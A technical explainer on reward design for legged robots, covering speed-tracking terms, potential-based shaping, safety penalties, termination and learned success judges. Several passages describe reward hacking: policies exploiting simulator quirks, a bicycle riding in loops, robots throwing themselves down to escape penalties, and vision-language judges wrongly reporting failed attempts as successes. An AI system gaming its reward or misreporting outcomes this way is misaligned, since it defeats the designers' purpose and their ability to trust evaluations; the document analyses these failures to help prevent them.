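# Reward design for robots: balancing task success, safety and energy use

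## What a robot's reward function is

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program lets a robot act, usually in simulation, scores what happens at each instant, and adjusts the controller to score higher. The controller, called the policy, is a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do. The reward function is the formula that computes the score. For walking robots, engineers mostly write it by hand, and it has to express in a single number how well, safely and smoothly the robot carries out its task and how much energy it uses.

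A four-legged robot might weigh 15 kg, have 12 motors, three in each leg, and be commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s. It would be a little heavier than the Unitree A1, a commercial robot of about 12 kg that many research groups use. Whoever writes the robot's reward function decides, knowingly or not, how to trade speed against falls and battery use.

### From sensors to motor torque

Fifty times a second, the policy receives a list of numbers and outputs another. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal using the velocity and turning rate of its body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the policy's previous output and 108 measurements of the terrain around it. In most work on four-legged robots, the output is a list of target angles for the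 joints, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024), so the 15 kg robot needs 12 of them.

A simpler controller in each joint turns the target into torque:

$$\tau = k_p(a - \theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here $a$ is the target angle, $\theta$ the measured angle, $\dot\theta$ the joint's speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains for stiffness and damping. *CPG-RL* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2022) used gains of 100 and 2 on the A1. With these gains, a target 0.1 radians ahead of a resting joint produces a torque of 10 newton-metres. If the joint is already turning towards the target at 2 radians per second, damping reduces that torque by 4 newton-metres. This controller typically updates 1,000 times a second, which is 20 times for each action of a policy running at 50 hertz. Ha and colleagues point out that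 the joint never reaches its target during motion. The target works more like the far end of a spring, which the policy moves to set a force.

At the start of training, the network's parameters are random and the robot collapses. In each training cycle, the current policy drives many simulated copies of the robot for a short stretch, the reward function scores every step, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make actions more probable if they led to more reward than a second network had predicted. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies at once on one graphics card, with 24 steps per copy between updates. They made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes, during which the copies accumulated 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time. The scale has stayed much the same. For example, *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports 4,096 copies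 and 50 decisions a second for the policy that supplied its training data. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used different algorithms to train two-legged robots to walk in 15 minutes (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*).

The next step is sim-to-real transfer, which means running the trained policy on a physical robot. Simulators get friction, motor behaviour and sensor noise slightly wrong, so Rudin and colleagues varied the ground's friction from robot to robot, added noise to the observations and shoved the simulated robots every 10 seconds. The policy stayed fixed on the hardware, where no reward function runs, so whatever behaviour the reward produced in simulation carries over.

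Simulation also lets the designer base the reward on quantities that the policy never receives. In one experiment, Bellegarda and Ijspeert gave the policy only the state of the internal oscillators that pace the legs and whether each foot was touching the ground. The reward depended on body speed, which the simulator computes exactly. The trained policy still walked at 0.46 to 0.47 m/s in a second simulator when commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s, and it also worked on the physical A1.

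### Reward, return and discounting

The reward $r_t$ is the score for one time step. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted. The course notes *0. RL Basics* write it for an episode that ends after $H$ steps as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Rudin and colleagues used 0.99. By a common rule of thumb the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which makes 100 steps at 0.99, or 2 seconds at 50 decisions a second.

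The weight on future rewards fades gradually, with no sharp cutoff at 2 seconds. A reward one second ahead is multiplied by 0.61, at two seconds by 0.37, at five seconds by 0.08, and at ten seconds by less than 0.01. Suppose a hasty step earns the 15 kg robot an extra 0.1 points now but leads to a stumble five seconds later that loses it 1 point. The stumble lowers the return by only 0.08, so training favours the hasty step. A battery that runs flat after an hour has effectively no weight, so designers penalise energy use as it happens.

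One could lengthen the horizon by raising the discount. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on rocket-type engines rather than robots, sets the discount from a physical time window: $\gamma = 1 - \Delta t / T_h$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions and $T_h$ is the window. A ten-second window at 50 decisions a second would need a discount of 0.998. Credit or blame for each outcome would then have to be divided among 500 actions instead of 100, which makes learning harder. Seo and colleagues found a lower discount, 0.97, helpful for plain speed tracking, and kept 0.99 for the harder job of imitating whole-body human motion. The horizon in seconds also depends on the decision rate. Bellegarda and Ijspeert also used 0.99, but their policy made 100 decisions a second, so their horizon was one second.

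### The weighted sum

Nearly all reward functions for walking robots have the form

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Each $r_i$ is a reward term, such as speed tracking or energy use, and each $w_i$ is its weight. Multiplying the terms together is possible but less common. Seo and colleagues put the traditional count for humanoids at 20 terms or more and managed with fewer than ten. Bellegarda and Ijspeert needed six for the A1:

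| Reward term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | $f(v_x^* - v_x)$ | 0.75 |
| Sideways speed | $f(v_y^* - v_y)$ | 0.75 |
| Turning rate | $f(\omega_z^* - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | $-v_z^2$ | 2 |
| Roll and pitch rates | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Work | $-\lvert\tau\cdot(\dot q^{\,t} - \dot q^{\,t-1})\rvert$ | 0.001 |

An asterisk marks a commanded value. The function $f(x) = \exp(-x^2/0.25)$ equals 1 when the error $x$ is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Each weight is also multiplied by the time step of 0.01 seconds, so the weights in the table are in points per second.

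The forward-speed line rewards the task itself. At 0.8 m/s under a command of 1 m/s, the error is 0.2, $f$ is 0.85, and the robot gets 0.64 of the available 0.75 points. The sideways line works the same way and, when the command is to go straight ahead, rewards the robot for not drifting. The turning line rewards it for holding its heading. The vertical-speed line is the first penalty. A body that bobs up and down at 0.2 m/s loses $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$ points a second. The roll and pitch line penalizes rocking, at 0.05 points a second for a combined rate of 1 radian per second. The work line is meant to limit energy use, but the printed formula multiplies torque by the change in joint speed, whereas mechanical work is torque times the change in joint position.

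The table is this short partly because the policy does not output joint targets. Instead, it sets the pace and amplitude of four oscillators, one per leg, which already fix the rough shape of a step. Policies that output joint targets usually need more reward terms. Rudin and colleagues use nine, including penalties on joint torque and on abrupt changes of target, and a reward for keeping each foot in the air longer.

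A weight's size is a poor guide to its term's importance, because the quantities being weighted differ in scale. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) uses weights that range in magnitude from 20 for body height to 0.0000002 for joint acceleration. The sum of squared joint accelerations over 12 joints easily reaches the hundreds of thousands, while an error in body height is a few hundredths of a metre.

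Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how. The terms in the lower half of the table depart from that advice, since preventing bobbing, for example, is not the robot's goal. They are included because a simulated robot can move at 1 m/s in many ways, many of which would shake a physical robot apart.

### Why the terms conflict

Under the six lines of the reward function, the 15 kg robot earns 1.26 points a second for standing still, only 0.74 less than the 2.00 it would earn for walking perfectly. It earns almost nothing on the forward line because it misses its target speed by 1 m/s, and $f(1)$ is only 0.018. But it earns full points on the sideways and heading lines because it drifts neither sideways nor off its heading.

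Walking has a higher return than standing still only if its penalties total less than that 0.74. With the published weight of 2, a bob of 0.2 m/s reduces the reward by 0.08, so walking is clearly the better choice. A designer might raise the weight to 20 to protect a camera on the robot's back. The same bob would then reduce the reward by 0.80, and standing still would have the highest return unless the robot could find a much flatter gait.

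The other aims conflict in similar ways. Standing is the safest behaviour on level ground and takes far less energy than walking, so the safety and energy terms both work against the task. A robot shoved from the side needs to take a fast, jerky step, which a smoothness penalty discourages. Dragging the feet saves energy at every stride, but a toe can catch on an obstacle that a higher step would clear. The policies of Rudin and colleagues always settled on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or an oddly high or low body, and the team had to tune the reward weights before a policy was fit for the physical robot. Ha and colleagues describe balancing task rewards against regularising terms as laborious.

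### Reward, task metric and limits

Because the reward mixes so many things, it is a bad measure of success. People instead judge the robot by a task metric, which they keep separate from the training reward. For the 15 kg robot, this could be the share of trials in which it covers 20 m in under 22 seconds without its body touching the ground, along with the energy used per metre. Rudin and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot crossed the terrain with no contact on its body, and reached nearly 100% on stairs with steps of up to 0.2 m. Total reward would have been a misleading measure during training, because it fell as better policies moved on to harder terrain. Bellegarda and Ijspeert found that, under the same six-term reward, policies that set joint targets directly reached returns similar to those of the oscillator policies, but with unnatural gaits that depended on quirks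 of the simulator.

That is a mild case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by behaviour that the designer did not intend.

Designers can discourage an outcome with a penalty, a termination or a constraint. A penalty is a negative reward term, so the policy will still learn the penalised behaviour whenever that behaviour gains more reward from other terms than it loses. A termination ends the training episode when a condition such as a fall is met, so the robot loses all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward per step, that loss equals about 100 steps of reward. A constraint is a limit on a measured quantity, such as average motor torque, that the policy must stay within while it maximises reward. Training can enforce the limit through an automatically adjusted weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Rudin and colleagues applied a small penalty when the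 robot's knee hit the ground and ended the episode when its body did.

An episode can also end because time runs out, and this must not count as a failure. One study with a 20-second limit therefore added the predicted future return to the reward at each time-out. Without that correction, the total reward was roughly 10% to 20% lower.

Designing a reward function starts with the task term, because a robot that gets no reward for walking will not walk. The designer then adds terms for safety, preferred motion and energy use, and sets the weight of each term. If no weight gives an acceptable result, the designer can use a constraint instead. The designer next looks for behaviour that exploits the formula and tests the robot against the task metric. These checks often send the designer back to the task term.

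## Writing the reward for completing the task

### Reward at success or at every step

The simplest task term is a sparse reward, which gives the robot 1 point when it succeeds and nothing at any other time. It rewards exactly what people want from the robot, does not prescribe a method and gives a policy little to exploit. A dense reward instead scores every step, for example by how close the robot's speed is to the commanded speed.

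The 15 kg robot would learn nothing from a sparse reward of one point for covering 20 m. With an untrained policy, the robot collapses within moments, so none of 4,096 simulated copies would ever get that far. All of them would score zero, which would give the training algorithm no basis for favoring one action over another. Even at 1 m/s, the robot would take 1,000 time steps to earn the point, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step would reduce the point's value at the start to only 0.00004.

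Sparse rewards work when the policy already succeeds occasionally. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a physical robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 5% of monkey trials and 10% of drawer trials. A person then gave 1 point for each success and 0 for each failure. After 6,000 training steps, or at least 86 attempts, the success rates were 75% and 90%.

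A walking policy that starts from random parameters doesn't succeed even occasionally, so it needs a dense reward, which scores every step. The designer has to choose what to score, and the robot will learn to maximize that quantity even when doing so conflicts with the goal.

### Scoring the error in speed

For a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the obvious quantity to base the reward on is the error $e$, the commanded speed minus the actual speed. A designer can penalise its square, $-e^2$, or use the bounded score $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ that Bellegarda and Ijspeert used for the A1. The table compares the two rewards and shows how much each increases when the robot reduces its error by 0.1 m/s.

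| Error (m/s) | Squared error | Gain from 0.1 m/s less error | Bounded score | Gain from 0.1 m/s less error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −9 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If a robot is standing still under a command of 1 m/s, the squared error gives it 0.19 points for the first 0.1 m/s of speed. The bounded score, with the A1's weight of 0.75, adds only 0.016 points a second for the same change, and the penalty on vertical speed cancels that gain if the body bobs at 0.09 m/s. Under a command of 3 m/s, the bounded score gives a standing robot no usable signal.

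The bounded score still has advantages. Close to the target it is about four times as steep as the squared error, so it rewards precision more strongly. An error of 0.2 m/s lowers the reward by 0.15 points instead of 0.04. The bounded score also limits the effect of a brief, large error. A shove that throws the robot 3 m/s off its command subtracts 9 points under the squared error, enough to outweigh every other reward term, but at most 1 point under the bounded score. Finally, a reward based on squared error is never positive. If it dominates the sum, a robot that cannot yet walk loses reward at every step, and it can stop the losses by falling over and ending the episode.

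A designer can strengthen the weak signal at standstill by starting training with slow commands. When the command is 0.3 m/s, a standing robot scores 0.70, and its first 0.1 m/s adds 0.15. The designer can also widen the curve by replacing 0.25 with 1, which raises the score at an error of 1 m/s to 0.37. But the wider curve gives 0.96 at an error of 0.2 m/s, so the robot gains less by correcting small errors. The curve's shape also limits which compromises between speed and energy a designer can reach by changing the weights.

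### A commanded speed or a place to reach

Tracking a commanded speed suits a robot that a person steers with a joystick. In a cluttered room, something has to choose the commands, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, argue that a separate planner would have to choose cautious ones. They wanted a four-legged Unitree Go1 to run between obstacles, so they rewarded it for being at a given place by the end of the episode. Their two position terms have the form

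$$\frac{1}{1+(d/\sigma)^2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{1}(t > T - T_r)}{T_r}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the robot earns this reward only in the last $T_r$ seconds.

Suppose the 15 kg robot has 8 seconds to reach a spot 6 m away, and $T_r$ is 2 seconds. It earns the full task reward if it arrives within 6 seconds, whether it walks steadily at 1 m/s or runs at 3 m/s and waits. Going around a chair doesn't reduce this reward if the robot still arrives in time. Under speed tracking, the robot would lose reward whenever it slowed down or stepped aside to avoid the chair.

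He et al. used two position terms, each with a weight of 60. One has $\sigma$ set to 2 m, to draw the robot in from a distance, and the other has $\sigma$ set to 0.5 m, to make it stop at the right spot. A robot still 6 m away at the end scores 0.10 on the wide term and 0.007 on the narrow one. An exponential curve with the same 2 m width would have given it 0.0001, which is practically no signal.

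These terms are zero for most of the episode. With a discount of 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a reward 6 seconds ahead counts for only 5% of its value. He et al. therefore added a term that is calculated at every step. It equals the robot's forward speed divided by 4.5 m/s while the robot faces within 105 degrees of the goal, and 1 once the robot is within 0.5 m of it. The Go1 cannot reach 4.5 m/s, so it always gets more reward at the goal than while running, and gains nothing by prolonging the run. Smaller terms cover its heading and posture on arrival and penalise standing idle far from the goal while facing the wrong way. The policy also receives the time left, because without it the same position and speed could lead to very different rewards.

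The Go1 reached a peak speed of 3.1 m/s. A second policy took over when a collision looked likely. Unlike the first, it tracked commanded speeds, using the same bounded score as the A1.

### Shaping, and a bicycle that went in circles

The speed term in *Agile But Safe* is an example of shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress to make a task learnable. Shaping can go wrong. In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the policy learned to ride in a loop, because it collected reward each time it approached the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

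Suppose the 15 kg robot gets 1 point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 10 m away, and no penalty for moving away. Walking straight to the goal earns 10 points. Walking in a circle 2 m across earns 2 points per lap, because half of each lap brings the robot 2 m closer. Without discounting, five laps earn as much as walking to the goal, and six laps earn more.

Subtracting 1 point for every metre the robot moves away from the goal would stop it from gaining reward by circling. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule that also works with discounting in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

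### Why the payments cancel

The rule needs a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. Minus the distance to the goal in metres is a natural choice. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is, in the notation of the course notes *Inverse RL*,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training uses. Over three steps, the discounted payments add up to

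$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After $n$ steps, only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains.

If the robot walks a loop of $n$ steps back to its starting state $s_0$, the total is $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s_0)$, which is zero without discounting. With discounting, the robot would collect the same total by standing still for $n$ steps, so walking the loop gains it nothing.

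As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Suppose the robot starts 10 m from its goal, with a discount of 0.99. If it walks to the goal and stays there, it collects 10 points of shaping reward in total. If it stands still forever, it collects 0.1 points at every step, which also comes to 10 after discounting. Circling forever earns 10 as well. From any given state, shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

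Shaping can still speed up learning, because the robot gets useful feedback sooner. A step that brings it 2 cm closer immediately earns 0.12 points, compared with 0.10 for a step on the spot. Ideally, the potential of each state would equal the highest return the robot could get from there. The best action would then always score zero and any worse action would score less, so the robot would only need to look one step ahead. For some learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward.

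Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A different bonus could still be harmless for a particular robot, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy. Training with a neural network may settle on a worse one, and a poorly chosen potential can make that more likely. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the result is for a single agent in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount in the formula must also match the one used in training. If a robot is rewarded for the plain change in distance while training discounts later rewards, it can gain net reward by approaching and then retreating, because the penalty for retreating comes later and counts for less.

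When episodes end, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ differs from one policy to another. Setting the potential to zero at every ending restores the guarantee, but a robot that falls 3 m short of its goal then receives 3 points as it falls. Its total shaping reward is still 10, the same as for every other policy, so any penalty for falling has to come from another reward term.

The theorem doesn't cover most reward terms for walking robots. A robot walking in a circle earns the speed score on every lap, as it should if the command is to walk in a circle. Penalties on energy and jerky motion are meant to change which policy is best, so the designer has to get their weights right without the theorem.

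### When no sensor reports success

A simulator provides the robot's exact speed and position, but a physical arm that has to put a toy on a towel usually has no sensor that detects whether the toy is there. A person can watch and label each attempt, but training may take hundreds. A learned model can judge success instead. One option is a classifier, a network trained on labelled images of success and failure at a particular task. A vision-language model is more flexible because it takes the task as a written instruction along with the images.

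*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge of this type. It receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other camera. The model then scores "true" and "false" as possible answers, and a formula converts the two scores into a probability of success. The judge was noticeably worse at telling successes from failures in unfamiliar settings when it received only the final frame.

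Lee and colleagues had their judge rate each attempt's progress from 1 to 5 instead of labeling it a success or failure. In simulation, policies trained on a learned judge's progress ratings improved faster than policies trained on a learned judge's success-or-failure labels. They did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's own success signal.

The most dangerous error for training is a false success, when the judge accepts a failed attempt and the robot earns reward for it. Many papers report only balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is compatible with an average false-success rate anywhere from 0 to 46%.

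One of the 14 sources consists of 30 failed attempts at scripted kitchen tasks, so it directly gives the rate at which judges accept failures as successes. For six of the judges, the table shows how many of the 30 attempts each accepted, next to the judge's mean balanced accuracy on the other 13 sources.

| Judge | Failures accepted, of 30 | False-success rate | Balanced accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
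| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 8 | 27% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13 | 43% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 47% | 0.69 |
| RoboReward-8B | 30 | 100% | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0 | 0% | 0.51 |

These rates come from only 30 attempts and are unstable. In a second run with different settings, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 13 of the failures and Gemma accepted 11. RoboFAC-7B, a judge built to detect robot failures, got a perfect score, but this does not show that it can tell failures from successes, because it labels nearly everything a failure. On another source it rejected 28 of 30 real successes, so a robot trained on its verdicts would rarely earn a reward.

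The judges did well when they could infer a failure from which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no judge exceeded 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it tended to judge unclear attempts successful. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

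Newer models still judge success less accurately in some settings than in others. Chen found that GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on one type of low-cost arm, but 77.8% on 459 attempts from eight other settings. RoboJev, which was trained partly on recordings of the low-cost arm, scored 95.2% on that arm and 78.2% in the other settings. Its probabilities in those other settings were often too low, which suggests that it was more likely to miss successes than to report false ones. Not all judges are therefore biased towards success, and a designer has to measure a judge's bias on the robot in question.

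Some remedies reduce false successes. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on training a robot policy together with a learned simulator, reports that its judge accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. A stricter threshold will usually reject more real successes too. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the region that decides the outcome, which raised Gemini's mean balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. But on the 30 kitchen failures, the number it accepted rose from 13 to 15. Specialised training does not always help either, since all five purpose-built judges they tested scored below the general models they were made from.

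Early in training, even a fairly good judge can give most of its rewards to failed attempts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also accepts 20% of failures. It will reward 4 or 5 successes and 19 failures. If the errors are random, training can still make progress, because a success is more likely to earn the reward than a failure. The robot-arm experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. With RoboReward-8B as the judge, the policy succeeded in 50% of trials on the monkey task and 80% on the drawer task, compared with 75% and 90% under human labels. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, it succeeded in only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences could be chance.

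The same judge, RoboReward-8B, accepted all 30 kitchen failures, so a judge that is useful on one task can be useless on another. Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones, because training reinforces any kind of failure that the judge reliably accepts. A robot hand has fooled human judges in this way. Chen built RoboJev's verdict into a reward function but did not measure its effect on training, and warns that a controller could exploit the judge's mistakes.

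## Writing the reward for safe behaviour

A robot rewarded only for walking at 1 m/s loses no reward for scraping a table leg, as long as it keeps its speed. To prevent this, the designer has to add reward terms, which can only use quantities that the simulator computes. The designer therefore has to define "safe" as a list of specific events, each with its own penalty.

### Events that a simulator can detect

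Each motor has a maximum torque and speed, and each joint has a stop at either end of its range. Designers normally add such physical limits to the reward as costs, according to Ha and colleagues. For the Go1, He and colleagues penalised the last stretch before each limit. Their torque term is

$$-20\sum_{i=1}^{12}\max(0,\;|\tau_i| - 0.85\,\tau_{i,\text{lim}})$$

where $\tau_i$ is the torque of motor $i$ and $\tau_{i,\text{lim}}$ is its limit. If the limit is 30 newton-metres, the penalty starts at 25.5, and a torque of 27.5 costs 40 points. The other safety terms work in a similar way:

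| Event | What the term measures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Torque near the limit | Newton-metres above 85% of the limit | 20 per newton-metre |
| Joint speed near the limit | Radians per second above 90% of the limit | 20 per radian per second |
| Joint angle near its stop | Radians beyond 95% of the range | 20 per radian |
| Tilted body | Squared sine of the tilt angle | 20 at 90 degrees, 5 at 30 degrees |
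| No foot on the ground | Yes or no | 20 |
| Undesired collision | Yes or no | 100 |

The same weight of 20 has very different effects on excess torque and joint overshoot. An excess torque of 5 newton-metres incurs the same penalty as a collision, but a joint would have to overshoot by 5 radians, most of a full turn, to be penalised as much.

How hard a robot works its motors depends on the task term as well as the limit terms. He and colleagues trained a second policy with the same limit terms but rewarded it for tracking a commanded speed. Both policies reached about 4 m/s in simulation, but peak torque was 35.5 newton-metres for the speed-tracking policy and 23.5 for the one trained to reach a target location.

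The designer can detect a fall from contact between the body and the ground, a tilt beyond some angle, or a body height below some minimum. Whether contact with an object counts as a collision depends on which part of the robot touches it. Feet have to touch the ground, so He and colleagues counted a foot contact as a collision only when it was horizontal, as when a foot kicks a step. They counted any contact on the body, thighs or calves, except that the robot may drop to its knees when the emergency policy takes over, because this helps it brake.

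Some published penalties are too small to have much effect. Rudin and colleagues set the penalty for knee and shank contacts at 0.001 points a second per contact, while perfect tracking of speed and turning rate earned 1.5 points a second. If ANYmal had dragged one knee the whole way, it would have lost less than 0.1% of the reward for perfect tracking.

A simulator may also miss a collision. Checking for contact takes computing time, so Rudin and colleagues gave collision shapes only to the feet, shanks, knees and body. If a thigh swings through an obstacle in such a simulation, no contact registers and no reward term can penalise it. A simulator also misses self-collisions, such as one leg striking another, unless it checks the robot's parts against each other.

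### Force on a person

For contact with a person, the amount of force matters, so a suitable penalty grows as the force $F$ rises above a limit $F_{\max}$: $-w\max(0, F - F_{\max})$. The two forces are easy to swap by mistake. *BarlowWalk* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated two-legged robot with a penalty on the force under its feet, but the printed formula has $F_{\max} - F$. With a limit of 300 newtons and the paper's weight $w$ of 0.002, a foot that lands softly at 100 newtons would lose 0.4 points, and a foot that stamps at 500 newtons would lose nothing. This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in the code would train the robot to stamp.

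In 2016, the international standards body ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits the force robot arms may exert on people working next to them. For sustained contact, it allows 140 newtons on the chest, 130 on the lower leg and 65 on the face. A brief impact on the chest or lower leg may reach twice the sustained limit. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an anonymous web page, reports that ISO has since merged the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, a standard for industrial robots.

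The 15 kg robot could easily exceed these limits. It weighs 147 newtons, so it would exceed the sustained limit if it came to rest on someone's shin. If it walks into the shin at 1 m/s and stops within 0.05 seconds, the average force is 300 newtons, above the impact limit of 260. Padding that stretches the stop to 0.1 seconds would halve the force to 150 newtons. At 3 m/s, the force would be 450 newtons even with the same padding.

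A simulated force only roughly approximates the real one. Most simulators for legged robots treat contacts as rigid, which Ha and colleagues call a limitation when the robot touches something soft. A designer can use the simulated force to discourage forceful contact, but has to measure the real force on hardware.

The limits were also written for robot arms, which generally stay in place when they stop. A legged robot can collapse onto someone when its motors lose power. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, pointed out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps for balancing robots in industry: the ISO standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal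 care robots does not apply in industrial settings.

ISO's planned standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, so its requirements could still change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a July 2025 start and a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in 2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by an operator. It would not cover the 15 kg robot in a home, or anywhere under joystick control.

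### Penalising each step, penalising once, or ending the episode

After defining an event, the designer can subtract points at every step while it lasts, subtract them once when it begins, or end the episode. Suppose the 15 kg robot earns 0.04 points per step for walking well, which is 2 points a second. The table shows how much reward the robot loses under each method, with a discount of 0.99. It leaves out any walking reward the robot misses while the episode continues.

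| Method | Contact lasts 0.2 seconds | Robot stays down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points at every step | 1 | 10 |
| 5 points once | 5 | 5 |
| Termination | 4 | 4 |

A penalty at every time step suits events that do more damage the longer they last, such as a dragging knee, and it gives the robot a reason to end them. It does little to discourage a violent impact, which may last only one or two time steps.

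A one-off penalty suits impacts better, but it gives a fallen robot no reason to get up because the robot has already lost the points. It can also favour the wrong kind of contact, since a robot that brushes a wall five times loses five times as many points as one that leans on it.

Ending the episode when the robot falls requires no penalty weight, and the effective penalty grows as the policy improves because the robot loses more future reward by falling. It also saves computing time that would go to robots lying on the floor. However, the policy never practises getting up, and if the remaining steps would have had negative rewards, falling lets the robot avoid them.

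### When falling pays

Early in training, the penalties for jerky motion and high torque can easily outweigh the little reward that a clumsy robot earns. Suppose its total is −0.1 points per step and will stay there. With a discount of 0.99, its future is worth

$$\frac{-0.1}{1-0.99} = -10$$

If a fall subtracts 5 points and ends the episode, falling at once gives a return of −5, which is better than the −10 for never falling. Falling after $k$ more steps gives $-10 + 5\times 0.99^k$, which is −7 for a fall one second later. The sooner the robot falls, the higher its return, so training will reinforce the robot for throwing itself to the ground.

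Raising the fall penalty above 10 points makes falling worse than continuing, but only if the robot loses no more than 0.1 points per step. On harder terrain it might lose 0.3 per step, which makes its future worth −30, and the designer would have to raise the penalty again, to above 30.

A bonus for every step that the robot stays upright addresses the cause. With the 5-point fall penalty, any bonus above 0.05 makes staying up better than falling, and a bonus of 0.2 raises the total to +0.1 per step and future reward to +10. The emergency policy trained by He and colleagues included such a bonus, with a weight of 5 next to 10 for tracking the commanded velocity. The fastest turn commanded in training was 3 radians a second, and a robot that ignored this command would lose 4.5 points per step, which is less than the bonus.

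A large bonus can make the robot too cautious. At 1 point per step, a fall forfeits 100 points of bonus, compared with 4 points of reward for walking. Early in training, most attempts to walk end in falls, so the robot may learn to stand still and never discover that walking earns more reward. Removing the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls would also take away the incentive to fall, but a humanoid could then collect reward while lying down.

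### Clipping the total at zero

Another repair is to replace any negative total with zero:

$$r_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i r_i\Big)$$

The total future reward can then never be negative, so the robot never gains by ending the episode early. The designer doesn't have to estimate how large a bonus would be enough.

However, clipping negative totals to zero weakens every penalty. A robot whose terms add up to −0.1 gets the same zero reward as one whose terms add up to −10, so becoming less clumsy doesn't increase a robot's reward until its total rises above zero.

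Clipping the reward at zero also limits how much the robot can lose in a single step. If the 15 kg robot is earning 0.04 points per step and hits a person, a 100-point penalty reduces that step's reward to zero, so the robot loses only 0.04 points. One-off penalties for collisions and falls therefore have to be added after the clipping.

The cap also favours short, violent motion. Suppose a movement incurs torque penalties totalling 1 point. If they are spread evenly over 50 steps, they reduce the total reward by the full point, because each step's reward stays positive. If they all fall in a single step, the cap limits the reduction to 0.04. A torque penalty meant to protect the gearboxes could therefore train the robot to jolt them.

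Clipping can also undo the guarantee for potential-based shaping. The guarantee depends on the robot losing points when it moves away from the goal. Clipping removes that loss whenever the other reward terms don't outweigh it, so the robot may again gain reward by walking in circles.

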